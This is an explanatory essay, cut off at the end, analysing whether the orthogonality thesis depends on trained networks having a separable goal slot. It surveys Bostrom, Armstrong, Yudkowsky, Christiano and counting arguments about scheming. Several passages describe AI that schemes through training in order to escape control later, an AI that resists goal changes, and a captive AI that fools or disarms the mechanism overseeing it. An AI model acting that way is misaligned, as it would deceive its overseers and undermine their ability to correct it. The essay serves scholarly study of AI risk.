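# Whether the orthogonality thesis for trained AI systems depends on a goal slot

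## Four claims that go by the name of orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an artificial agent's level of intelligence does not determine its goals. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without changing its position on the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he claimed that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", whether it was very intelligent or not. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's examples, a machine of any level of intelligence could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, or filling the future with paperclips.

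People use the orthogonality thesis in arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to the thesis, high intelligence does not always bring good aims, so even a very intelligent machine might still need supervision. Some critics reply that today's AI systems are neural networks, which have no separate compartment where anyone could put an arbitrary goal. Whether this reply weakens the thesis depends on which version is meant, because people have used the name for at least four different claims.

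Some of the trouble comes from the word "intelligence", which Bostrom uses narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, which is all that "intelligence" means here. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan extremely well. The narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but Bostrom uses it because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a system can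 be powerful even if philosophers would call it irrational.

Bostrom also cautions that a very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he further limits the thesis to what is logically possible. He writes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, would be easy in practice.

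### A planner with a goal slot

The thesis is easiest to picture in a program that plans by explicit calculation. For each available action $a$, the program estimates how probable each outcome $W$ is, scores the outcome with a function $U$ (the utility function), and adds up the scores weighted by the probabilities:

$$E[U \mid a] = \sum_W P(W \mid a)\,U(W)$$

Then it performs the action with the highest total. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow models a superintelligent agent with the same sum in *Instrumental Divergence*. He notes that schools of decision theory disagree about how to understand the probabilities, but agree that a rational agent maximises a quantity of this kind.

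Suppose the program runs a small workshop and has two options. Starting the wire press has a 0.9 chance of producing 1,000 paperclips, and making splints has a 0.8 chance of supplying 40 patients. Either option produces nothing if it fails. When $U$ counts paperclips, the press scores 900 and the splints score 0, so the program starts the press. If we replace $U$ with a count of patients supplied, the scores become 0 and 32, and the program makes splints. The probabilities and the code that compares the scores stay the same.

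Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, calls this kind of design fully factored. It has a world model that predicts consequences, a reward function that ranks them and a planner that searches for the best plan, and a programmer can replace any of the three without affecting the others. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, calls the separable part that holds the goal the "goal slot". He calls the rest of the system (its world model, planning and skills) the "goal-achieving engine". In the workshop program, the goal slot is a single function that anyone who can read the code can find.

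### A network without an obvious one

Developers build today's leading AI systems differently, by training neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the network on many examples or tasks, scores the results, and uses a procedure called gradient descent to shift all the weights together, each by a small amount in the direction that would have improved the score. When the network learns by acting, the score is called reward, a number that a program or a person assigns to what the network did. The result of training is a policy, a rule spread across the weights that turns situations into actions.

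The reward plays a different role from $U$. The planner uses $U$ every time it acts, whereas the reward is part of the training set-up and affects the network by changing its weights. Once training is over, the developers can delete the reward and the network will behave exactly as before. If the finished network has a goal, that goal must be somewhere in the weights, although nobody wrote it there.

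The goal may not be in any one place. Millidge points out that a policy learned directly for one reward function, without a planner, may be very bad under another, so the system's skills have the old goal built into them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules, and they conclude that we shouldn't expect training to produce a goal slot. Carlsmith is less sure, and calls it "a very open question" how far real models are divided internally into a goal and an engine.

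### Knowing what people value, and caring about it

A system's value knowledge is how well it can predict what people value, approve of or intend. This is separate from whether any of that motivates it. A good con artist, for example, may know what his victim hopes for better than the victim's friends do. In the planner, facts about people enter through $P$, and $U$ determines what the program does with them. A paperclip-counting planner whose owners might switch it off has good reason to predict accurately what would alarm them. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the paperclip maximiser knows what we value but doesn't choose its actions on that basis.

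Something similar, though more modest, happens with real language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that combine several abilities, to see whether the models would fully use abilities they were known to have. Most did not do so consistently. Failing to use a skill fully is different from understanding human values without caring about them, but the result does show that testing what a model can do is not enough to establish what it pursues.

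*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes knowledge and utility are separate by treating them as independent variables. In living things the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems right as a warning about the formula, since $P$ and $U$ are separate symbols only because somebody wrote them that way. It leaves open whether a trained network keeps knowledge and utility separate, and whether someone could build a machine that does.

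### The four claims

With this vocabulary the claims are easy to state.

1. *Design-space orthogonality*: for almost any final goal and any level of intelligence, some possible system has both.
2. *Separability*: a given system really divides into a goal slot and a goal-achieving engine, so that one can refill the slot without changing the rest.
3. *Training independence*: across the capable systems that training produces, goals are uncorrelated with value knowledge.
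4. *Training gap*: a substantial share of the capable systems that training produces with good value knowledge pursue something other than what people value.

Design-space orthogonality is an existence claim. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, sets practicality aside and claims only that for any given goal system, an implementable algorithm of extremely high intelligence exists in theory. Arbital's version is "there exists at least one possible agent", and that agent can come from anywhere in the space of designs. A single design that is hard to redirect is therefore not a counterexample. Arbital describes one such design, a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl. Its goals can only be direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to redirect towards making diamonds out in the world.

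Separability is about the structure of one particular system, so it can be true of the workshop program and false of a network. It presumably comes in degrees. Millidge makes a closely related distinction between orthogonality in design (someone could construct an AI for any goal) and orthogonality at runtime (a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates). Runtime switching isn't quite the same as separability, since a system might have a slot whose goal only its builders can change, but an argument against one will usually count against the other.

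Training independence is a statistical claim about the population of systems that a given training process produces. Stating it requires a way to measure goals, because goals are not numbers. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that correlating intelligence with motivation requires picking a particular set of values and measuring how closely each system conforms to it. The crudest measure is whether a system pursues what people value or something else. By that measure, training independence means that the share of systems pursuing something else is the same among those that understand people well as among those that understand them badly.

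The training gap concerns only the systems that understand people well, and what share of them pursue something other than what people value. In an invented example, 90% of systems with poor knowledge of human values pursue something else, compared with 20% of those with good knowledge. Knowledge and goals are then strongly correlated, so training independence is false. But a fifth of the well-informed systems still have other aims, which most people would consider a training gap.

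Training independence doesn't guarantee a gap either, since the share of misaligned systems could be one in a thousand in both groups. People who believe in independence tend to add the premise that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals and that training in effect draws from the whole range. With that premise, nearly every system would be misaligned, which implies the gap but is a much stronger claim. The gap can exist even if training ties goals quite closely to value knowledge.

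### What follows from possibility

Design-space orthogonality could be true while the other three claims are all false. This would happen if some clever program were possible for every goal, but each of these programs were so tangled that nobody could redirect it to a new goal, and every training method people can actually run produced systems that care about what people value whenever they understand people well. A paperclip maximiser would still be a possible program, which is all that design-space orthogonality requires, but no training run would ever produce one.

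Arbital's article states this limit explicitly. It leaves open what human researchers would want to build, and it names further claims separately. One of these, "implementation dependence", is the claim that the development methods within human reach are varied enough to yield both AIs that share our values and AIs that don't. This is stronger than design-space orthogonality because it concerns methods people could use, but it gives no frequency for either outcome.

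If one highly intelligent system had a slot that accepted any goal, design-space orthogonality would be true at that level of intelligence, because refilling the slot would produce the required systems. That is probably why the thesis and the picture of a slot so often appear together. But neither having a slot nor lacking one would settle either claim about training. Training might reliably fill a slot with the right goal, and Carlsmith thinks worries about power-seeking are quite compatible with messy goal-directedness, his term for goal pursuit that arises from mixed heuristics, desires and skills.

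In practice, people mix up these claims. Armstrong opens his abstract by describing Bostrom's thesis as the idea that final goals and intelligence levels are "independent of each other", which sounds statistical, and then argues for a narrower version about which agents can exist and which goals humans could give them. Bostrom remarks that an AI with a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what builders will find easy, and it doesn't follow from the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives more examples, including a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues that cites Bostrom for the statement that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". The same post reports two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have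 no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. These samples are too small to show how common the confusion is, and one respondent pointed out that "no relationship" might just mean that neither logically implies the other.

More recent work can still be read either way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that having trained a very capable AI "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals". This is Bostrom's claim if the point is that capability alone guarantees nothing, but if the point is that training guarantees nothing, it is a different claim and would need evidence about training. Gallow makes a similar distinction, writing that one can accept that intelligence is compatible with a wide range of desires and still think an AI trained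 for some task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might have wanted. He calls the concern fair but sets it aside to test the rest of Bostrom's argument on the assumption that desires are drawn at random.

Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Arbital, complained that one can read the thesis as "true-but-useless" when defending it and "useful-but-implausible" when drawing conclusions from it, perhaps without noticing the switch. Separating the four claims turns his complaint into two answerable questions. Which of the claims do arguments for catastrophic risk depend on? And if trained networks turn out to have no goal slot, which of the claims does that refute?

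## The view that orthogonality is only about possible designs

If trained networks turn out to have no goal slot, the people who first argued for the orthogonality thesis can reply that this does not refute their claim, which was about which minds are possible. They were arguing against the hope that a clever enough machine would work out the right morality and then act on it. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong writes that his paper succeeds if it makes people who hold this hope argue for it instead of assuming it. To answer them, he only has to establish design-space orthogonality.

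### Bostrom's arguments

Bostrom begins by warning against judging all minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which the covers of old science fiction magazines showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman, and didn't ask whether a giant insect would notice it. Even so, an alien would be a product of evolution, so we could reasonably guess that it cares about food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not have evolved, and Bostrom concludes that it need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

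The number of possible minds makes orthogonality more intuitive, but it proves little. If describing a mind takes a million bits, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, so a claim that some mind has a given property has a great many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concedes in the Arbital article that this argument works for any property, including a belief that 2 + 2 = 5. In the comments there, Geraschenko compared it to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. Yudkowsky answered that the size of the space was only the first and crudest of several arguments.

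Bostrom's philosophical argument addresses a more specific worry, that enough intelligence always brings certain beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, and that anyone who holds these beliefs is moved to act on them. If so, a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't exist. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If Hume was right, a paperclip maximiser could hold these beliefs without being moved to act on them.

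But many philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom looks for ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. A stronger desire might outweigh them, as when a machine is somewhat motivated to be kind but has a standing desire for paperclips that is a hundred times stronger. Or a system might never acquire those beliefs, however intelligent it became. Bostrom also imagines a system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire, although its builders can still direct it at any goal they like.

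That last possibility is hard to reconcile with the idea that Bostrom had a goal slot in mind, since the system he describes has no recognisable desires to put in one. He also remarks that a system may count as having a motivation only if the motivation is functionally integrated with how it makes decisions, which doesn't describe a detachable module either.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that each of these arguments relies on a premise that one could believe but that might be false. If the premise were true, it would imply that intelligence does not determine motivation. This is a good objection to anyone who uses the arguments to estimate how often that is the case. It is weaker against a claim about possibility, because only one of the arguments has to succeed for Bostrom to show that a paperclip maximiser is possible.

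### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. He makes much the same exceptions as Bostrom, for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and for goals too complicated for the agent to handle. He also doesn't claim that an agent can move freely from one goal to another. Since it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent, he only has to show that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

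Armstrong's first step is theoretical. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which does at least as well at reaching its goals as any other agent, up to a constant. It has a place for a utility function, and he says that it works with any function. No computer can run AIXI, and its computable versions need impractical amounts of computing power.

Armstrong uses a thought experiment to extend the argument to machines that could exist in our world. Suppose we give an AIXI-like agent some goal $G$ and all the resources it wants, and ask it to design an efficient machine that fits into our world and pursues $G$. If the agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though nobody will ever run the experiment. So anyone who denies the thesis for $G$ has to say that the agent must fail, that a human society with a million years and huge resources must also fail, and that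 no pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could ever produce an efficient machine with that goal.

Armstrong is right that these denials are extraordinarily strong, but he has only shifted the burden of proof, not proved that the super-agent succeeds. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that a law tying intelligence to motivation could exist without our knowing of it, and that the law of gravity would have seemed wildly improbable to anyone who guessed at it long before its discovery. However, only a very strict law would undermine Armstrong's conclusion, which is compatible with a mere tendency for intelligent systems to have good goals.

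The second step concerns AI at about the human level. Armstrong claims that if we could build such systems at all, we could build them with more or less any goal. This is easy for a machine with an explicit utility function, because the function is "packaged neatly and separately" from the part that calculates. He then drops the assumption that the goal is separate, on the grounds that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans don't work that way. Armstrong therefore raised this problem himself and built the rest of his case without a goal slot, though critics of the slot sometimes write as though nobody on the other side had noticed it.

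Armstrong instead argues from human examples. A digital copy of a person's brain would be an AI with that person's goals, and human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Builders could make these goals more extreme, for instance by rewarding a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, he suggests, they might edit the goals directly, taking a copy of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips". He adds that builders could combine several agents into one, or make an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate someone else's plans.

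Armstrong's oddest proposal is the most relevant to the goal slot. Someone who threatens you with a gun can make you walk dogs or fill in forms with great care, without changing how intelligent you are. Armstrong suggests building a machine that works the same way. An intelligent part values its own survival above everything else, and a simple part measures progress towards $G$ and punishes or erases the intelligent part when there isn't enough. $G$ can be any goal the simple part is able to check, so this is a way to add a goal slot to a system that never had one.

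The obvious weakness is that the intelligent part may find it easier to disarm the gunman or fool the gauge than to pursue $G$. $G$ may also be something the machine pursues only under threat, rather than its final goal. Armstrong expects that a humanlike captive would soon adopt the goal as its own, but this is a guess about psychology and proves little.

The third step extends the result to superintelligence. Armstrong distinguishes two opposing claims. *Convergence* is the claim that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. *Incompleteness* is the weaker claim that there are some goals no such superintelligence could have. Against convergence, he argues that designers who want a machine with goal $G$ will do whatever they can to stop its goals from drifting. Convergence would require nearly all of them to fail, including those who anticipated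 the problem. He also asks why anyone who expects designers to fail should expect their failures to produce the same small set of goals.

He admits that this works less well against incompleteness, since it is easier to believe that a few goals are out of reach than that most are. So he adds an argument from oracles, superintelligent systems that only answer questions. If someone could build an oracle, they could presumably ask it how to achieve $G$ and connect it to something that carries out the answers. Anyone who thinks no superintelligence could pursue $G$ therefore has to deny that people could build oracles or general-purpose planners, or repurpose the planning ability of a superintelligence.

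The second and third steps go beyond design-space orthogonality because they concern what humans could build, not just what could exist. But they don't address how often it would happen. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Armstrong opposes only convergence, which is a needlessly strong claim, and that one can reject convergence and still expect the motives of superintelligent systems to be strongly correlated, as human motives are. That seems correct, and it is compatible with Armstrong's argument.

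### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's case in the Arbital article starts with aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special difficulty. We'd ask how many each plan would produce and look for plans that would produce many. We'd also keep growing food, because we'd need to eat to keep making paperclips. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need to answer the same ordinary factual questions.

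The weak form of the thesis is that because the goal of making paperclips is tractable, some agent in the design space pursues it. "Tractable" excludes goals that nobody could work towards whatever they were paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be "twisted or complicated or inefficient" or have strange blind spots when it thinks about itself, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

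Yudkowsky says the strong form would be false if a machine could go on wanting paperclips only because of a defect that kept it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it worse at planning. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not have this defect, so it could be better at making them. Yudkowsky thinks there is no reason for such a defect to exist. The paperclip maximiser never considers what is valuable, so it doesn't disagree with us about value. It only works out which actions lead to more paperclips, and it can be right about that.

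He also argues that the machine wouldn't want to change. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that considers becoming kinder will foresee fewer paperclips. Geraschenko objects that this shows only that such agents will try to keep their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

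Although the article doesn't discuss it, the story of the aliens implies that a good deal of human planning ability can be used for many purposes, even without a goal slot. On Armstrong's account, humans are among the systems that have no clean, separate utility function, yet we can readily imagine a person planning for paperclips, or for anything else, if the pay is high enough. The story doesn't show whether wanting paperclips for their own sake would be equally easy, since the paid person still wants the money.

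### Where the slot sits in the proof

It helps to write the two claims side by side. The weak form says that for every tractable goal $U$ there is an agent $A$ that pursues it intelligently:

$$\forall U\;\exists A:\; A \text{ pursues } U$$

A design with a perfect goal slot satisfies a stronger condition. There is one design $D$ which, with any tractable goal in its slot, pursues that goal intelligently:

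$$\exists D\;\forall U:\; D(U) \text{ pursues } U$$

The second line implies the first but not the other way round, so one design with a replaceable $U$ is enough to prove the weak form, whatever the internal structure of trained networks.

This makes the proof sound easier than it is, because the slot has to accept nearly every goal. AIXI is a poor example. Armstrong treats it and its computable versions as working with any utility function. But if Yudkowsky is right that AIXI-tl can only have goals about its own sensory data, its slot could hold "make my camera show paperclips" but not "make paperclips". Yudkowsky regards this as a limit on one architecture, and adds that some agents' goals may change as they become more intelligent.

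Yudkowsky bases the proof on other constructions. He says researchers can write formulas for agents that optimise any given goal, although these agents are larger than their environments. More realistic work on "tiling agents", which can rewrite themselves while keeping their goals, also allowed any utility function. In early 2017, the computing time of the best such design was still roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements it reasoned about. With the simplest function of that kind, $2^{2^n}$, a statement of size 10 would take about $10^{308}$ steps.

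So the formulas prove the weak form only for minds that nobody could run. For minds that could physically exist, the case depends on Armstrong's thought experiment and a similar challenge from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says that anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sapient life must believe that these slow procedures can become efficient when the goal is to protect sapient life, but never when the goal is paperclips. It's hard to see why that would be true. Discovering that today's networks lack a goal slot wouldn't make it true, since that would be a fact about some networks rather than every efficient design.

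### The price of an arbitrary goal

The strong form is more open to challenge because it limits how much efficiency an agent can lose by having a particular goal. In the comments under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky tried to agree on that limit with a participant he addresses as Paul, evidently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky suggested that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the maximiser's relative efficiency approaches 100% as systems become more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high on either reading, but he was willing to call orthogonality "very likely" if 50% efficiency was enough.

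One way Christiano imagined the thesis failing is very close to the goal slot objection. Every medium-sized piece of a system's behaviour might have to reflect its goals, leaving no general-purpose pieces that could serve an arbitrary goal. He thought the literal form of orthogonality almost requires that a system can contain arbitrarily large computations that are mostly independent of its goals. This is the same idea as separability, so on his strict standard, evidence that capable systems' goals can't be separated from the rest of their computation would count against the strong form.

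Showing that trained systems have no goal slot wouldn't refute the strong form of the thesis, though. One network might make paperclips and another splints, each with its goal so thoroughly mixed into its skills that nobody could redirect it. If each is as good at its task as the task's difficulty allows, the strong form is true of both goals, even though neither network has a slot. To refute the strong form, a critic has to show that mixing goals with skills hinders a system more for some goals than for others. Christiano suggested that it might, because a complicated goal takes more storage and more internal communication to influence every part of a system.

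He also worked out roughly how much a small handicap would matter. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies at random by about a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), and one project has a 5% disadvantage. If the two vary independently, its chance of winning is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right) \approx 0.48$$

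where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The disadvantage costs it two percentage points. It would cost more with many competitors, or over a long contest in which luck averages out. Christiano called such a loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He also thought that human values were a much more likely victim than paperclips, so that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

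*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, puts more weight on long-run competition. It accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser is a possible design, and denies only that competition would favour one. To keep such a goal, a machine has to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and keep translating between the two. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. The essay concludes that rivals who value intelligence and power for their own sake would have an advantage, but gives no reassurance that they would treat humans well.

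If this translation does take extra work, it contradicts the strong form, because Yudkowsky says that a special difficulty in continuing to pursue a goal would count against his claim. But the essay doesn't estimate how much extra work is involved, and the concept of a paperclip seems easy to handle for a mind that can master physics. The essay also concedes that a system with a stupid goal might win quickly and suppress all its rivals before selection could act. Millidge's objection in *Orthogonality is expensive* is also about the extra work required. These objections can succeed against the strong form without affecting the weak form.

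### Goals that depend on the environment

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish "strong" and "weak" versions of the thesis by environment, a distinction unrelated to Yudkowsky's. In their strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with any final goal in every environment. In their weak version, more or less any level of intelligence and final goal are compatible in at least one environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong version.

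The counterexamples come from game theory. A machine promises Alice a reward if she plays Nice, but once she has done so, it no longer has any reason to give her the reward. She foresees this and plays Mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nice is worth 10 paperclips to the machine, Mean is worth nothing and the reward uses up 3. If Alice trusts the promise, the machine ends up with 7 paperclips, and otherwise it gets none. It would therefore benefit from letting her see it rewrite its utility function to subtract 5 for each broken promise. Keeping the promise would then score 7 and breaking it only 5, so Alice could safely play Nice. The machine changes its final goal because doing so gets it more paperclips, which was its old goal.

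Miller and colleagues think that how much a machine would change its goals depends on how powerful the agents around it are. In their view, a machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change its goals, and the full thesis applies to it. A machine with a few other powerful agents around it would make some changes, and machines in desperate competition with their equals might give up almost all of their original goals. Bostrom had already listed social signalling among the reasons an agent might alter its goals. Miller and colleagues add that the changes would depend on the agent's intelligence, so they count them against orthogonality and not only as exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals.

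The counterexamples don't refute Armstrong's version, since he claims only that certain agents can exist, not that their goals will last. They also rely on something very like a goal slot, because the machine has to find its own utility function, rewrite part of it and let others see the result. Those steps would be much harder for a system whose goals were spread through billions of weights, so this argument against orthogonality is weaker if trained networks have no slot.

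### Is the thesis trivial?

The weak form may not be worth defending if it is so easy to defend. Nora Belrose, one of the two critics of counting arguments mentioned earlier, holds roughly this view. *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (Belrose, 2024) introduced a long video discussion of the thesis between Belrose and the psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Belrose wrote that the thesis is false, and that "even if it were true it'd be trivial".

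This is less contradictory than it sounds. She thinks suitable definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" can make the thesis trivially true, but that these are bad definitions. She calls Yudkowsky's strong form "pretty obviously false", because knowledge and skills are not value-neutral and because training data is harder to get for some goals than for others. She also accuses Bostrom of inferring probability from possibility.

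Her critics on the forum largely accept the word "trivial", though they prefer "obvious". They reply that the thesis was meant to be obvious, but somebody still had to state it because some people deny it. One of their examples is Yudkowsky himself, who in his early writings favoured building a superintelligence because he thought it could discover the meaning of life. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* similarly describes the thesis as a reminder that AI minds need not be like human minds, not a claim about how they must be.

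One of these critics grants that current technology can make it hard to get an AI to pursue some goals as competently as others, but takes the strong form to be about whether an AI tries to pursue a goal at all, not how competently it does so. That reading is hard to square with Yudkowsky's wording, which does rule out an inefficient agent. A better reply to the point about training data is that a shortage of examples might make paperclip maximisers rare or clumsy without making the goal itself a handicap. Neither reply addresses the claim that knowledge is not value-neutral. If acquiring the knowledge always brought certain values with it, some combinations of intelligence and goal would be harder to create.

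The need to state the obvious version depends on the audience. The Arbital article supports Belrose more than one might expect. It reports that Yudkowsky knows of nobody familiar with the advanced arguments who thinks that sufficiently capable AI systems automatically adopt human-friendly goals. But Armstrong was writing mainly for philosophers, and some moral realists believe that a truly rational superintelligence would see what is worth pursuing and pursue it.

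Even a trivial thesis has some use against people who expect intelligence alone to make an AI nice. Yudkowsky thinks the thesis matters because it is possible to build a nice AI and also possible to try and fail, in which case the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". Engineers may find both points too obvious to mention, but those who expect a good result usually expect it from the training rather than the intelligence, so they don't dispute the thesis.

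## The view that trained networks have no goal slot to fill

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are among those who expect a good result from training. Their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it plans to escape human control later and pursue its own goals. They put the probability that future AI systems will start scheming spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". They think the main argument for expecting schemers works only if networks have a goal slot.

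### The counting argument

A counting argument is an inference from "more possible goals of this kind fit the training data" to "training will probably produce one". Suppose we train a network to run the workshop and reward it for every patient it supplies with splints. A network whose final goal is to supply patients with splints will earn a high reward. But a network whose final goal is to make paperclips, count sand or calculate digits of pi may earn just as much, if it predicts that we would retrain it for neglecting the splints and so keeps making them until nobody can interfere. Vastly more goals could lead a network to make splints as a cover than for the patients' sake. If training is equally likely to arrive at any of these goals, it will almost certainly produce a schemer.

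Belrose and Pope take this argument from a report by Carlsmith, who calls it the strict counting argument. He doesn't fully endorse it, because training might favour one kind of network even if there are many more of the other. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a network to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

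In a talk, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, used three religious figures to make the count. Each figure stands for a kind of AI, and God stands for the people who train it. Christ wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther looks up what God wants in the Bible. Blaise Pascal does what God wants because he expects punishment otherwise. Hubinger counted essentially one Christ, a larger number of Luthers because there are many equivalent Bibles, and a huge number of Pascals because someone who obeys out of fear can care about anything.

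### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network overfits when it gives the right answers to its training examples but fails on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute something fairly specific, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. So there are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, and by this reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

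They work out the numbers for an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are $10{,}000^2 = 100{,}000{,}000$ possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function from pairs to answers picks one of those sums for each pair, so the number of possible functions is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

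The training set contained 992 problems. If we require the right answer on all of them and allow any answer on the rest, the number of functions left is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

All of these functions have a perfect training score, and exactly one is addition. By a rough calculation, about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of them gets more than half of the other problems right, a share too small for the software Belrose and Pope tried. The real network did generalise to problems it hadn't seen, though at those odds no network should ever learn to add.

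The count also conflicts with the fact that wider networks usually generalise better in practice. It implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most functions are bad. Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new examples while keeping their training scores, and found many such networks close to the ones that ordinary training produces. In one test where guessing would score 50%, the bad networks scored below 53% on new examples, compared with 98.5% for the ordinary network.

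In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this style of argument to one that creationists use. They count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, point out that almost none of them would work, and conclude that a working one could not have arisen by chance. But evolution doesn't draw sequences at random, nor does gradient descent draw networks at random.

One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that networks avoid overfitting today partly because researchers spent years learning to prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This is a fair reason not to assume that good generalisation is automatic. But the parody still succeeds against the strict argument, because it shows that one kind of outcome can vastly outnumber another and still hardly ever happen.

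### When more doesn't mean likelier

Both counts rely on the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope argue that this principle, which seems obviously right for coins and dice, works there because people make dice to land on each face equally often. A falling die could come to rest at any angle, and if we gave every angle the same probability, we would expect to see dice balanced on their corners. Under the same principle, we could also give any event a probability of one half, because it will either happen or not.

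*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draws a chord (a straight line between two points on the circumference) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Each method treats different things as equally likely, and "at random" doesn't specify which method to use.

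The post applies this to AI goals with an example from biology. Of all possible DNA strings that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Evolution favoured legs quite strongly, though, so anyone who counted strings would wrongly expect intelligent animals to have none. According to the post, we don't know how hard it would be to set up training that favours AIs that don't kill us.

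A commenter replied that friendly goals will be a tiny fraction of almost any space we choose, unless we build very specific information into the choice. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" but, unlike Belrose and Pope, accepted that such counts provide some evidence. Carlsmith had defended a similar position by arguing that if Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, we should take seriously the idea that he ate at a Chinese one, even though he didn't choose at random. That seems right, but it doesn't support much confidence, because learning a little about Bob's tastes could easily change our minds. The commenter also thought that nearly all the work is figuring out how the details of training shift the odds.

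### Whether goals come before behaviour

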